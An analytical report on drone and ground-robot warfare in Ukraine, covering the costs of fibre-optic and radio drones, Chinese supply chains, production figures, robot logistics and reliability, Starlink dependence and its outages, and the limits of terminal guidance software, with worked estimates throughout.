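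Cost per hit also doesn't account for range or time. A $350 radio drone can't attack a target 40 kilometres away without a relay, so at that distance the choice may be between a cable drone and a far more expensive weapon. At a 9 per cent success rate, a crew needs about twelve radio drones for each hit. At 15 minutes a sortie, Jajcay's best time, that takes three hours, and the target may well move before then. Cable drones take about 20 minutes per hit on average.

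Whether a fibre-optic drone is worth its higher price depends mostly on the value of the target. An extra $3,000 is trivial if it destroys a howitzer before it can fire again, but a poor use of money against a single motorcycle. An army with a fixed budget could buy eight radio drones for the price of one long-range fibre-optic drone, so it makes sense to keep the fibre-optic drones for valuable targets and heavily jammed areas.

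The founder of TAF Industries, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the Financial Times that fibre for a 30-kilometre drone could cost almost $1,000. Many makers therefore prefer radio control and terminals for Starlink, an American satellite internet service. The terminals cost $300 and are hard to jam, but they need a view of the sky, and Starlink's owner can cut off an army's access. Russian forces have lost their access, and an American analyst told the Kyiv Independent that Russia has nothing comparable.

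### Motors, magnets, cameras and chips

Radio-controlled drones don't need fibre, but they still need Chinese parts. China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a RUSI study that drew on 18 interviews, many with people in the drone industry.

Motors are especially hard to replace. A hobbyist can build one by hand, but its magnets contain neodymium, and China produces about 90 per cent of that metal. One expert told Tollast that a buyer could insist on non-Chinese magnets but would pay ten times as much. Car and wind-turbine makers want the same magnets. Ukraine and NATO countries have announced plans to buy drones that could need 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. Europe produced 2,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025.

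Flight controllers, the circuit boards that keep a drone level and drive its motors, are easier to replace. A Chinese controller and its motor electronics cost about $70 in Ukraine in 2025, while a set that met US rules against Chinese parts cost about $180. The difference would add roughly a third to the price of a $350 drone. But some Ukrainian-assembled boards use the same chips as the Chinese ones, and a maker may not know where its chips came from. In a US survey of 200 manufacturers, 44 per cent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants.

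China has already used this position. In 2024 it withheld batteries from Skydio, a US drone maker, and it limits or closely examines sales of magnets to Ukraine. It also restricts exports of germanium, used in the lenses of good thermal cameras. In June and December 2024 it restated its ban on exporting drone technology for military use, yet in the first half of that year Chinese companies shipped $14.5 million of complete drones directly to Russia, 72 times as much as to Ukraine.

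That ratio exaggerates Russia's advantage. It implies that Ukraine bought only about $200,000 worth directly, but Ukraine gets most of its Chinese drones through resellers in other countries. Russia uses workarounds too. The Insider found that some Chinese sellers take payment through a Russian bank's Shanghai branch or in cryptocurrency. So far, export controls have more often delayed parts and raised their prices than made them unobtainable. Tollast thinks Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's supply in the near term, but sees a harder problem for NATO countries, which would have to expand production from a very low base.

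### How many drones Ukraine makes and uses

Published figures for Ukraine's output in 2025 differ by a factor of two, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSW | 2024 | Drones of all types produced | about 2.2 million |
| OSW | 2025, forecast | Drones of all types produced | over 4.5 million |
| OSW | 2025, forecast | FPVs produced | over 2 million |
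| Tollast | 2025, goal | FPVs bought | 4.5 million |
| Molloy | 2025 | FPVs produced | 4.5 million |
| Institute for the Study of War | 2025 | FPVs produced | about 3 million |
| Financial Times | 2026, plan | FPVs produced | at least 3 million |

Sources give 4.5 million both as the total for all drones, as in the forecast by the Polish research institute OSW (2025), and as the number of FPVs. Tollast calls it an indicator rather than a firm figure. Ukraine probably built between 2 and 3 million FPVs in 2025, since a plan for 3 million in 2026 would be a strange target, even as a minimum, if it had already built 4.5 million. A total of 2 to 3 million is 170,000 to 250,000 a month, which fits Molloy's estimate that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month. The lowest national hit rate one can calculate, 18 per cent, assumes that Ukraine made 4.5 million FPVs, so it is probably too low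 for them.

OSW adds that a typical brigade uses several hundred FPVs a month but needs about 2,500. Yet national output of 170,000 drones a month would supply 340 brigades at 500 each, far more than Ukraine has. Many of the remaining drones go to specialised drone units, while others go to training, sit in storage or don't work. The estimate of need fits the national figures better, since 100 brigades using 2,500 a month would need 3 million a year, the minimum planned for 2026.

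### How small defects ground many drones

More factories do not guarantee more working drones. Tollast heard that some Ukrainian-style production had yielded very few fully functioning drones, and that some Chinese suppliers found it cheaper to replace faulty parts than to test each batch. A hobbyist can wait for a replacement, but a crew at the front may discover the fault when a target is in view.

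Defects multiply across a drone's parts as failures do across the steps of a mission. If an FPV has 20 essential parts and each is sound 98.6 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work is

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75

A defect rate of only 1.4 per cent per part would thus ground a quarter of the drones, the share that Jajcay's team could not fly. Halving the defect rate would reduce the grounded share to about 13 per cent. An army that buys 200,000 drones a month would then have some 24,000 more working drones each month without any new factory.

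Large producers seem to improve. An executive told Tollast that some Ukrainian companies making 30,000 drones a month had raised their yields significantly. Ukraine is also trying to reduce the number of designs and manufacturers. Standard designs make testing and repair easier, but they let the enemy concentrate on jamming fewer types of radio. This matters less for fibre-optic drones.

### Attacks on the roads to the front

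Lorries carry drones, batteries and warheads over the last part of the route, on roads within reach of enemy drones. Russian strikes near Pokrovsk had already forced Ukrainian troops to carry supplies on foot in 2025. Fibre-optic drones made this worse because they could reach tree-lined roads that soldiers had thought safe, according to News Sniffer.

Supply is severely limited when soldiers must carry drones on foot. If an FPV with its battery and charge weighs five kilograms, a soldier with a 30-kilogram load can carry six, enough for about two hits at Jajcay's rate of roughly three delivered drones per hit. If fibre adds 3.5 kilograms to each drone, the same soldier can carry only three. Armies increasingly use ground robots for such deliveries.

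Ukraine attacks Russian depots and lorries 20 to 200 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russian forces used to keep depots 60 to 80 kilometres from the line but had moved them to 100 or 120 kilometres, sometimes farther. Moving a depot from 70 to 120 kilometres away lengthens each lorry's round trip from 140 to 240 kilometres. If driving time limits deliveries, the army then needs about 70 per cent more lorries to deliver the same load, and each lorry spends longer on dangerous roads. The new depots may still be within reach, since a Ukrainian unit has published footage of its drones hunting lorries up to 160 kilometres behind the front.

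Putiata also claims that some Russian units have cut their diesel use by up to 20 per cent. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some reduction is believable. Front-line units can run out of drones even when the army has plenty in storage.

### Onboard computers and imported chips

Expensive fibre makes software more attractive, because a drone that can navigate or finish its attack without a link needs neither a spool nor a clear radio channel. Makers usually run this software on a small computer between the camera and the flight controller, and Tollast credits powerful boards from the US chip designer NVIDIA with making automated targeting more accessible. An army using these drones no longer needs kilometres of Chinese fibre for each flight, but it still depends on imports for the computers.

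Each attack by a single-use drone destroys that computer, so the army needs a new one every time. Auterion, a US company, agreed in 2025 to ship 33,000 kits that add such software to drones in Ukraine. That is enough for about 1 per cent of the 3 million FPVs that Ukraine plans to build in 2026. The kit also needs a camera, which often comes from China.

Buying from allies removes some of the risk. Auterion makes its controllers in Texas and Kyiv, and the simple Raspberry Pi Pico board uses a chip made in Taiwan. But a war or blockade around Taiwan would interrupt those supplies, probably when many other armies wanted the same chips. Allies also have export rules, and American rules complicated Ukraine's purchases of Western drones in 2022, which made it more dependent on China. Russia still gets imported chips for its drones despite sanctions, but smuggled supplies are hard to rely on.

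A supplier can also affect a drone after selling it. Early in the war, Russia could use a receiver sold by the Chinese company DJI to locate the pilots of DJI drones. DJI said users could not switch off the signal that the receiver detected, and the Ukrainians eventually had to modify the drones' software. In March 2022, DJI users complained that an update stopped them from undoing automatic updates. An army that can't inspect the software on an imported computer faces the same kind of risk, with more serious consequences if that computer steers the attack.

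Replacing a missing part with a different model is harder on a drone that uses software to recognise targets. A pilot can get used to a slightly blurrier camera in a few flights, but recognition software developed with one camera may miss more tanks, or mistake more lorries for tanks, when a factory fits another. The army won't know how many more errors the software makes unless it tests it with the new camera. An army that runs out of onboard computers can't easily return to manual flying either. Onboard navigation reduces the training that pilots need, so after a year or two of relying on it, the army may no longer have enough people who can fly without it.

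## Ground robots in Syria and Ukraine

As drones made the last kilometres of road to the front too dangerous for lorries, Ukraine began sending supplies by ground robot. By October 2026 its robots were completing more than 31,000 missions a month, most of them simple deliveries under remote control. Russia had earlier tried an armed robot the size of a small tank in Syria, but in 2018 a researcher at Russia's defence ministry reported that it could not do its job.

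### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 carries a 30-millimetre cannon and machine guns, and its designers intended operators to control it from up to three kilometres away. Andrei Anisimov, of a defence ministry research institute, described its Syrian trials at a conference in April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the fullest English account of his findings. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away, which put them within range of enemy rifles.

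Operators lost control of the Uran-9 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* notes that nobody explained what "loss of control" meant, though the robot probably stopped working rather than driving or firing by itself. Neither Bendett nor Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives the hours of operation, so the 19 losses can't be converted into a rate.

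The suspension springs and the rollers that guide the tracks were unreliable, and the chassis needed frequent repairs in the field. The cameras could identify targets at no more than two kilometres, and one optical system produced many false signals. The cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure. Its mount and sights had no stabilisation, so the robot had to stop to fire it. As Bendett points out, an earlier publicity video showed the robot firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when parked, in a large open field.

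Anisimov expected such robots to be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. In the meantime, he recommended using them once, against fixed and well-defended positions, with repair crews nearby and never on their own.

### What Ukraine uses its robots for

Ukraine has put most of its ground robot effort into transport. Supplies for the front pass from large lorries to pickups, then to motorcycles and finally to soldiers on foot. Robots now replace the last stages. The Termit, a low tracked robot made by the Ukrainian company Tencore, carries about 200 kilograms, as much as ten soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later.

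About 95 per cent of that brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. But an officer at Ukraine's army command told The Insider's *Robots in arms* that supply and evacuation made up only 47 per cent of tasks, engineering work such as laying mines about 25 per cent, and combat and special tasks the rest. The brigade's figures look closer to normal. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* quotes Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 robots, as saying that "a very small number" were in combat roles.

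Armed robots have had some success in limited jobs. One with a heavy machine gun guarded a village crossroads for about six weeks. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes it as holding a position for over a month, but The Insider adds that operators drove it out every morning and brought it back every evening. That routine is consistent with Small Wars Journal, which names battery life and ammunition as the practical limits of such a defence.

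Some attacks have used no infantry. The Khartiia brigade made the first one in December 2024 near Lyptsi, with people steering every robot, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that robots and drones alone had captured a position and its defenders. A larger attempt seems to have failed that November near Lyman. Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* counted 28 robots, of which two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had anti-tank launchers and eight carried explosives to detonate against Russian positions. These sources said Russian forces had repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that Russian drones defeated the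 attack but thinks the next 28 robots might get through.

Anisimov was too pessimistic in his forecast about robots for guard duty and ambushes. His advice on attacks has held up better, because he recommended single-use weapons against fixed positions, and Ukraine's explosive-carrying robots are weapons of that kind.

### How many missions, and how many robots lost

The Ukrainian defence ministry's counts of ground robot missions have risen every month of 2026 for which it has published figures. The ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* covers January to July, and Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* gives the figure for November 2025. The numbers of units come from The Insider and Bidochko.

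| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | 67 | 44 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |
| July 2026 | 19,969 | – | – |
| October 2026 | 31,398 | – | – |

Between January and May, the number of missions and the number of units running them both almost doubled, so missions per unit stayed about the same. The growth came from robots spreading to more of the army's units, and it isn't evidence that the robots became more reliable.

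The ministry's monthly totals also don't show how many missions failed. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, explains that units log each successful mission and earn points for it to spend on equipment. Units track their completion and return rates, according to Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*, but the totals leave these rates out.

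Reports from individual units vary widely. Near Pokrovsk, supply robots lasted an average of two sorties. One officer said that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. But a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost only two robots in 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone. With so few losses, the company's true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 11 per cent per mission.

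The loss rate at Pokrovsk can't be typical. If every robot lasted only two sorties, October's missions would have used up about 15,700 robots, almost a third of the 50,000 that Ukraine planned to order in all of 2026. The Lowy Institute also cites a soldier whose unit used one Termit for 18 sorties in a month. At Pokrovsk's loss rate, fewer than one robot in 200,000 would survive that many sorties.

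The longest-surviving ground robot on record may be a Termit that, according to Tencore's chief executive, laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before FPV drones destroyed it. Each mine weighs roughly 10 kilograms, so at 20 to a load the robot must have made about 75 trips. The manufacturer chose this example, and the robot may have worked far behind the most dangerous ground.

Total losses are just as uncertain. Counts based on published photographs and videos had reached 207 Ukrainian robots and 71 Russian ones by April 2026. But Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that a single brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, one brigade would lose 207 in under four months, so the counts must miss most losses. Claims about enemy losses may be too high. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine claimed more than 4,000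 hits on Russian robots that year, yet its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was 3,213 on 23 November. Some robots may have survived a hit or been hit several times, but that may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the ground is harder than the air

A ground robot has to cross or go around mud, craters and fallen trees that a drone can fly over. The robot also loses radio contact more easily because its antenna is close to the ground.

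Mud takes energy. The force needed to keep a vehicle rolling is roughly its weight multiplied by a number that depends on the surface, perhaps 0.04 on a firm track and 0.3 in deep mud:

0.3 ÷ 0.04 = 7.5

A battery that drives the robot 30 kilometres on the track would therefore drive it only 4 kilometres through the mud, even if the wheels never slipped. The motors also work much harder, which heats them and their electronics. A robot commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* listed overheating electronics as a common fault and said that Ukraine's heavy black soil clogs wheels after rain. The Uran-9 had looked good in an open field, and the commander said that many models likewise passed their tests but failed on their first real mission, which was longer and over worse ground.

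Operators find it hard to judge obstacles through a camera close to the ground. Suppose the camera is 0.8 metres up and there is a ditch one metre wide, 8 metres ahead on flat ground. The operator can see only the top of the ditch's far wall, down to a depth of

1 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1 metres

Everything below 10 centimetres is out of sight, so a shallow rut looks the same as a trench deep enough for the robot to fall into. At 10 kilometres an hour, the robot reaches the edge in about three seconds. A former bomb disposal technician, writing for the Modern War Institute, once spent nearly forty minutes in Afghanistan inching a robot down a shallow ravine. It had four cameras, but none gave a clear view of what the tracks were about to hit. Ukrainian crews often fly a small drone overhead to help, but then the drone and its link have to work too.

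A ground robot has no crew to free it when, for example, a power line in an abandoned village tangles in its tracks, though a soldier could pull the cable out in a minute. The 92nd Brigade welded a hook to a Termit robot, named it "Mr. Hook" and now sends it to tow back stranded robots. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes one night when the driver needed several attempts to hook a robot that weighed nearly 270 kilograms with its load. Mud and ice can also block a robot's camera. During one winter evacuation, the wounded passengers wiped it clean themselves.

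Slow driving gives the enemy more time to find the robot. In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 kilometres away and return, an average of 2 kilometres an hour. An FPV drone hit it on the way, but the wounded soldier survived. Sources disagree about how visible robots are to thermal cameras. A 92nd Brigade commander told CEPA that electric robots give off little heat, while The Insider says they stand out brightly in cold weather. They could both be right, since a robot can be cooler than a petrol vehicle and still much warmer than frozen ground.

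### Radio relays, mesh networks and Starlink

*SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that radio between ground antennas reaches only a couple of kilometres, while supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres. One solution is to hang a relay from a tethered drone at 150 metres. Its developers say this extends the range to more than 40 kilometres, which is believable over open country, where the horizon from that height is about 44 kilometres away.

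In a mesh network, many small radios pass on signals for one another. If one fails, the signal can take another path. The 92nd Brigade's delivery robot can switch automatically among 16 connection points, and the brigade places some of these radios on other robots.

A Starlink terminal on the robot connects to satellites overhead, so neither distance nor hills between the robot and its operator break the link. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that Starlink has become the Ukrainian army's standard way to drive robots over long distances, although makers don't usually fit the terminals and units have to add them.

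Trees, rain and the shaking of the robot all degrade the satellite link. The terminal also uses GPS to work out its position, so heavy GPS jamming can cut the connection. There are so many terminals near the front that each may get as little as 10 megabits a second. The resulting poor video limits robots to about 10 kilometres an hour, so crossing 20 kilometres of dangerous ground takes two hours. One Ukrainian entrepreneur told Pultarova that robots should go at least twice as fast.

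The company commander from the 92nd Brigade once helped another unit, whose only link was Starlink, bring a casualty back 1.7 kilometres. The connection dropped every five metres or so, and the trip took two and a half hours. He thought that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. His own company lost only two robots in 60 missions. Backup links and the company's willingness to call off missions that look too risky probably explain part of the difference.

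### Starlink outages and cut-offs

On the night of 24 July 2025, a Starlink software failure cut the service along the entire front. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance (Reuters, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, 2025). The outage lasted about two and a half hours (Protz, *Starlink back online overnight*, 2025). A robot with no other link would have been stuck in the open for longer than it needed to cross the whole danger zone.

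Starlink failed again in September, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*. Terminals failed along the whole front at 7:28 a.m., and service began to return about half an hour later. The July failure happened without any enemy action, and an army can't repair a satellite company's software.

Russian troops also depended on Starlink, and Ukraine used this against them. At the end of January 2026, it arranged for terminals to lose their signal above 90 kilometres an hour, The Insider reported. That limit affected fast attack drones but not ground robots. Russian robots were affected in February, when only terminals on an approved list kept working. Most Russian units went back to radio, and their robots regularly lost the signal in low-lying ground. The Russians tried relays, escorting drones and fibre-optic cable. Some operators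 had to stay close to their robots, which removed much of the benefit of using them.

Ukraine kept its access to Starlink, but Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers designed to flood the network's frequencies. The jammers are meant to stop drones that fly deep behind Russian lines, but they would also cut off a ground robot that uses Starlink.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

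The head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems now used in combat are truly autonomous.

Bidochko, who cites this estimate, adds that most robots sold as autonomous follow a preset route or steer around simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

Longer trips without a human steering began to appear in late 2026. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that in November a Ukrainian robot covered almost 20 kilometres while its crew watched for mines and drones. In December Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported on an operation in which robots used Tencore's driving software. Tencore calls the operation the first of its kind, although in an earlier interview it had said its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's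 first.

Mukhina's robot followed a route that troops had scanned with a laser beforehand to make a three-dimensional map. The map shows the depth of a ditch that a low camera can't see into, but not a crater or fallen tree that appeared after the scan. The method therefore suits routes that a unit uses repeatedly, but those are also the easiest to ambush. One battalion commander told Euromaidan Press that he had seen crews use the same supply route for half a year, as if inviting Russian drones to attack.

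Autonomous driving software can keep a robot moving when its link drops, but it can't free one stuck in mud. It could also let one person supervise several robots, whereas each now generally needs its own operator. Remote-controlled supply is still the main use of ground robots because the routes are known, the decisions are few, and a failed trip usually means losing only a machine and its load.

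### When a lost robot is acceptable

Manufacturers and military units argue that robots are worth sending even if they often fail, because otherwise a person would have to go. Ukraine pays about $340,000 to the family of a soldier killed in action, and The Insider calculates that this would buy and deploy around 35 robots.

The argument holds up even under harsh assumptions. Suppose a position needs one tonne of supplies, only one robot in five arrives, and every failed trip destroys a $10,000 robot. Five Termit loads then take 25 trips and cost 20 robots, or $200,000. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need 50 trips. If each of those trips carries a risk q of death, the robots cost less than the death payments alone when

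50 × q × $340,000 > $200,000, so q > 1.2 per cent

That is about one death in every 85 trips, if a soldier's life is valued only at what the state pays the family. If a life is worth much more than that payment, the robots are worth using even when the risk to soldiers is much lower.

It is less clear how many lives robots have saved. The Modern War Institute and Euromaidan Press both attribute to Ukraine's General Staff the claim that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko traces what seems to be the same number to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use of robots could achieve, so it may be a forecast that others have repeated as an actual result. Crews still face danger from enemy drones when they drive the robots towards the front in vans, and soldiers waiting for water or ammunition suffer when a delivery fails.

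Armies also have to be willing to lose the machines. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, complained that Russian commanders fear losing expensive robots and find it easier to risk a soldier.

Evacuation robots need to be more reliable than supply robots, but only on the return trip, when they are carrying a casualty. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion reached a soldier who had been wounded 33 days earlier, after losing six robots in the attempt. The seventh hit a mine, drove another 37 kilometres on a damaged wheel and brought him out alive in an armoured capsule. Nobody died when the first six were lost, but losing the seventh on the way back could have killed him. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press reported, a drone hit a robot sent for two badly wounded men, and the robot stopped in the open and left them exposed. Commanders may still reasonably accept poor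 odds, because crewed rescues can go worse. CEPA describes one in which a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same casualty.

An armed robot that infantry rely on has to meet a much higher standard. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) finds that the robots' flaws are serious in an infantry role but matter less in support work. If the robot at the crossroads had worked on 95 per cent of days, the chance of getting through 45 days without a failure would have been

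0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10

The robot would have to work on about 99.8 per cent of days to have a 90 per cent chance of holding the crossroads throughout, because one day's failure could let the enemy through. A supply unit would be happy with 95 per cent, since it can send the load again the next day.

How often armed robots attack the wrong target also matters, but Ukraine's mission counts don't include it. Russian soldiers have surrendered to a robot armed with a machine gun, and Ukrainian robots have picked up elderly civilians from the same contested ground. An operator has to recognise such people in time, even on poor video. Losing the control link only strands a supply robot, but it leaves an armed one with a loaded gun and no operator, so designers must decide beforehand whether it can still fire.

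## Drones that finish the attack on a target a person has chosen

An FPV drone that loses its link a few hundred metres from a tank usually crashes, whereas a ground robot can stop and wait for the signal to return. Terminal guidance software lets the drone carry on to a target the pilot has already marked. Ukrainian companies have offered this software for small drones since 2023, and one says it raised a brigade's hit rate from 20 per cent to 80. Many crews who tried it in the first two years were much less impressed.

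### From the pilot's mark to impact

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module consists of a small camera and a circuit board. The module costs $50 to $100 and takes the place of an FPV drone's front camera. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio as usual, then zooms in on part of the picture to search it. When the pilot finds a truck and flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck. One program then follows the truck across the picture, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

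The simplest tracking software stores the patch of image inside the square. When the next frame arrives, it compares that patch with the image at every position near the target's last one and moves the square to the best match. At 30 frames a second, a truck going 10 metres a second moves only a third of a metre between frames, so the search area can be small.

The drone also has to fly to where the truck will be. RBC-Ukraine reported that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. At 20 metres a second, a drone needs 20 seconds to cover 400 metres, and in that time the truck drives 200 metres. Guidance software can compensate by turning the drone until the truck's bearing stops changing. If the bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide.

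Russian portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to CSIS, so a pilot can mark a target from 400 metres away and let the drone fly through the jamming. With VGI-9, another widely used system, a pilot whose signal weakens earlier in the flight can also make the drone hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then needs the video back to look for a target. If the link holds during the final dive, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot on a tank. Without the link, the software will probably bring the drone to the tank, but not to the weak spot.

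### How the software loses its target

A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that a successful lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills. Suppose a cheap camera takes in 120 degrees and produces a picture 720 pixels wide. Near the centre of the picture, an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres covers about

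(360 ÷ tan 60°) × w ÷ d ≈ 208 × w ÷ d pixels

A tank seen from the side is about 7 metres long, so it covers 15 pixels at 100 metres and only three at 500 metres. At three pixels, a haystack would look much the same. A lens with a 40-degree field of view would give the software 14 pixels at 500 metres, but the pilot would see far less of the surroundings.

Even a large target can be hard to follow if it resembles its background, because many patches of the picture then match the stored patch almost equally well. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit said in late 2024 that a target had to stand out sharply from its background, and that summer conditions made this especially difficult, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of a Forbes report. Shadow is also a problem, because a truck that drives under trees becomes darker and no longer matches the stored patch.

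Trees and smoke can also hide the truck completely. In two seconds behind a clump of trees, it moves 20 metres, which is about 42 pixels in the picture of a drone 100 metres away. The software has to predict where the truck will reappear, and may be wrong if the truck has turned or another vehicle comes out first.

When a truck turns, the camera may show its side instead of its rear. The software can adjust by replacing the stored patch with a newer one in every frame, but then small errors add up. A square that slips by a tenth of a pixel per frame will be 60 pixels off after 20 seconds, and by then the drone may be following a bush instead of the truck. This kind of drift might explain the Lancet that swerved away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris in January 2024.

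Software that has learned what trucks look like can find one again after it passes through shadow. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that this was among the biggest improvements in his product. But Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it mistook shiny puddles for vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

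Software that recognises targets can also move the mark a pilot has placed. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a pilot known as Mex said his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and would adjust a mark he had placed from two or three kilometres away. This is useful when there is one car on the road, but if two are side by side, the adjustment could put the mark on the wrong one.

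A drone can miss even when its software stays locked on the target. A Ukrainian soldier known as Bison said in *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* that a gust near the ground could carry a drone off course and that the software could not make a second pass on its own. A pilot who still had a video feed could pull up and try again.

### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

In March 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The report gives no count of flights and bases these figures on interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that they were correct. It puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots without such help at 30–50 per cent, so a crew that went from 40 to 75 per cent would nearly double its success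 rate.

The 80 per cent figure began as a forecast. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 per cent. CSIS's interviewees may have reached similar numbers from experience, but if they had all heard the same forecast, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

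The boldest claim comes from Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, who told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results from one brigade, the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 20 to 80 per cent. A company press release, reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025), claimed a two- to fourfold gain for 10 per cent more money. In an early trial, all ten launches hit, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. That is encouraging, but ten launches is a small sample. A drone with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would hit ten times in a row in about one in 20 such trials (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

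NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module called Underdog. In TechUkraine's *Ukraine’s NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025), its chief executive spoke of "tens of thousands of combat applications", a count of uses that may include misses. By autumn 2024, the company had delivered more than 10,000 units of its software to drone makers, and its chief operating officer could cite three tanks definitely destroyed and many strikes on supply targets. He said jamming around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike on video. The company's founder told ITKeyMedia that the first version needed eight months of fixes after it reached the front, many of them for problems that nobody could reproduce in a laboratory.

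The Bumblebee is an FPV drone from the US company Perennial Autonomy. Its software proposes targets and the operator chooses one. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports the number delivered but no hit rate. A reporter for Janes' *Special Report* (2026) watched a newer version chase small drones at a US Army range in July 2026. It brought some of them down, but once it lost track of a drone after locking on, and a handful of times it flew close and missed before succeeding. An operator said the software found it harder to pick out a drone against trees than against blue sky. Drones are harder to hit than lorries, but the background causes the same problem with both.

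### What crews found in 2024 and 2025

Ukrainian units first used guided FPVs in large numbers in March 2024, and by June most had lost interest. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the drone software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and that soldiers concluded guidance didn't work. He competes with that company, but later accounts from crews were not much more favourable.

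The Typhoon commander had tested guidance "a couple of times" and called the results "quite inconclusive". He also disputed that it outperformed people, saying a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could reach 80 per cent too. In 2025, a pilot in the 110th Mechanised Brigade called the technology raw and said it did badly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. In one of Volkov's operations against a hidden vehicle, the guidance came on only after the first hit. Volkov found it most useful when a target was already burning.

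In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who, after almost two years of testing, said guidance worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones but only "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. He added that Ukrainian forces struggled even to get guided quadcopters within range of a target.

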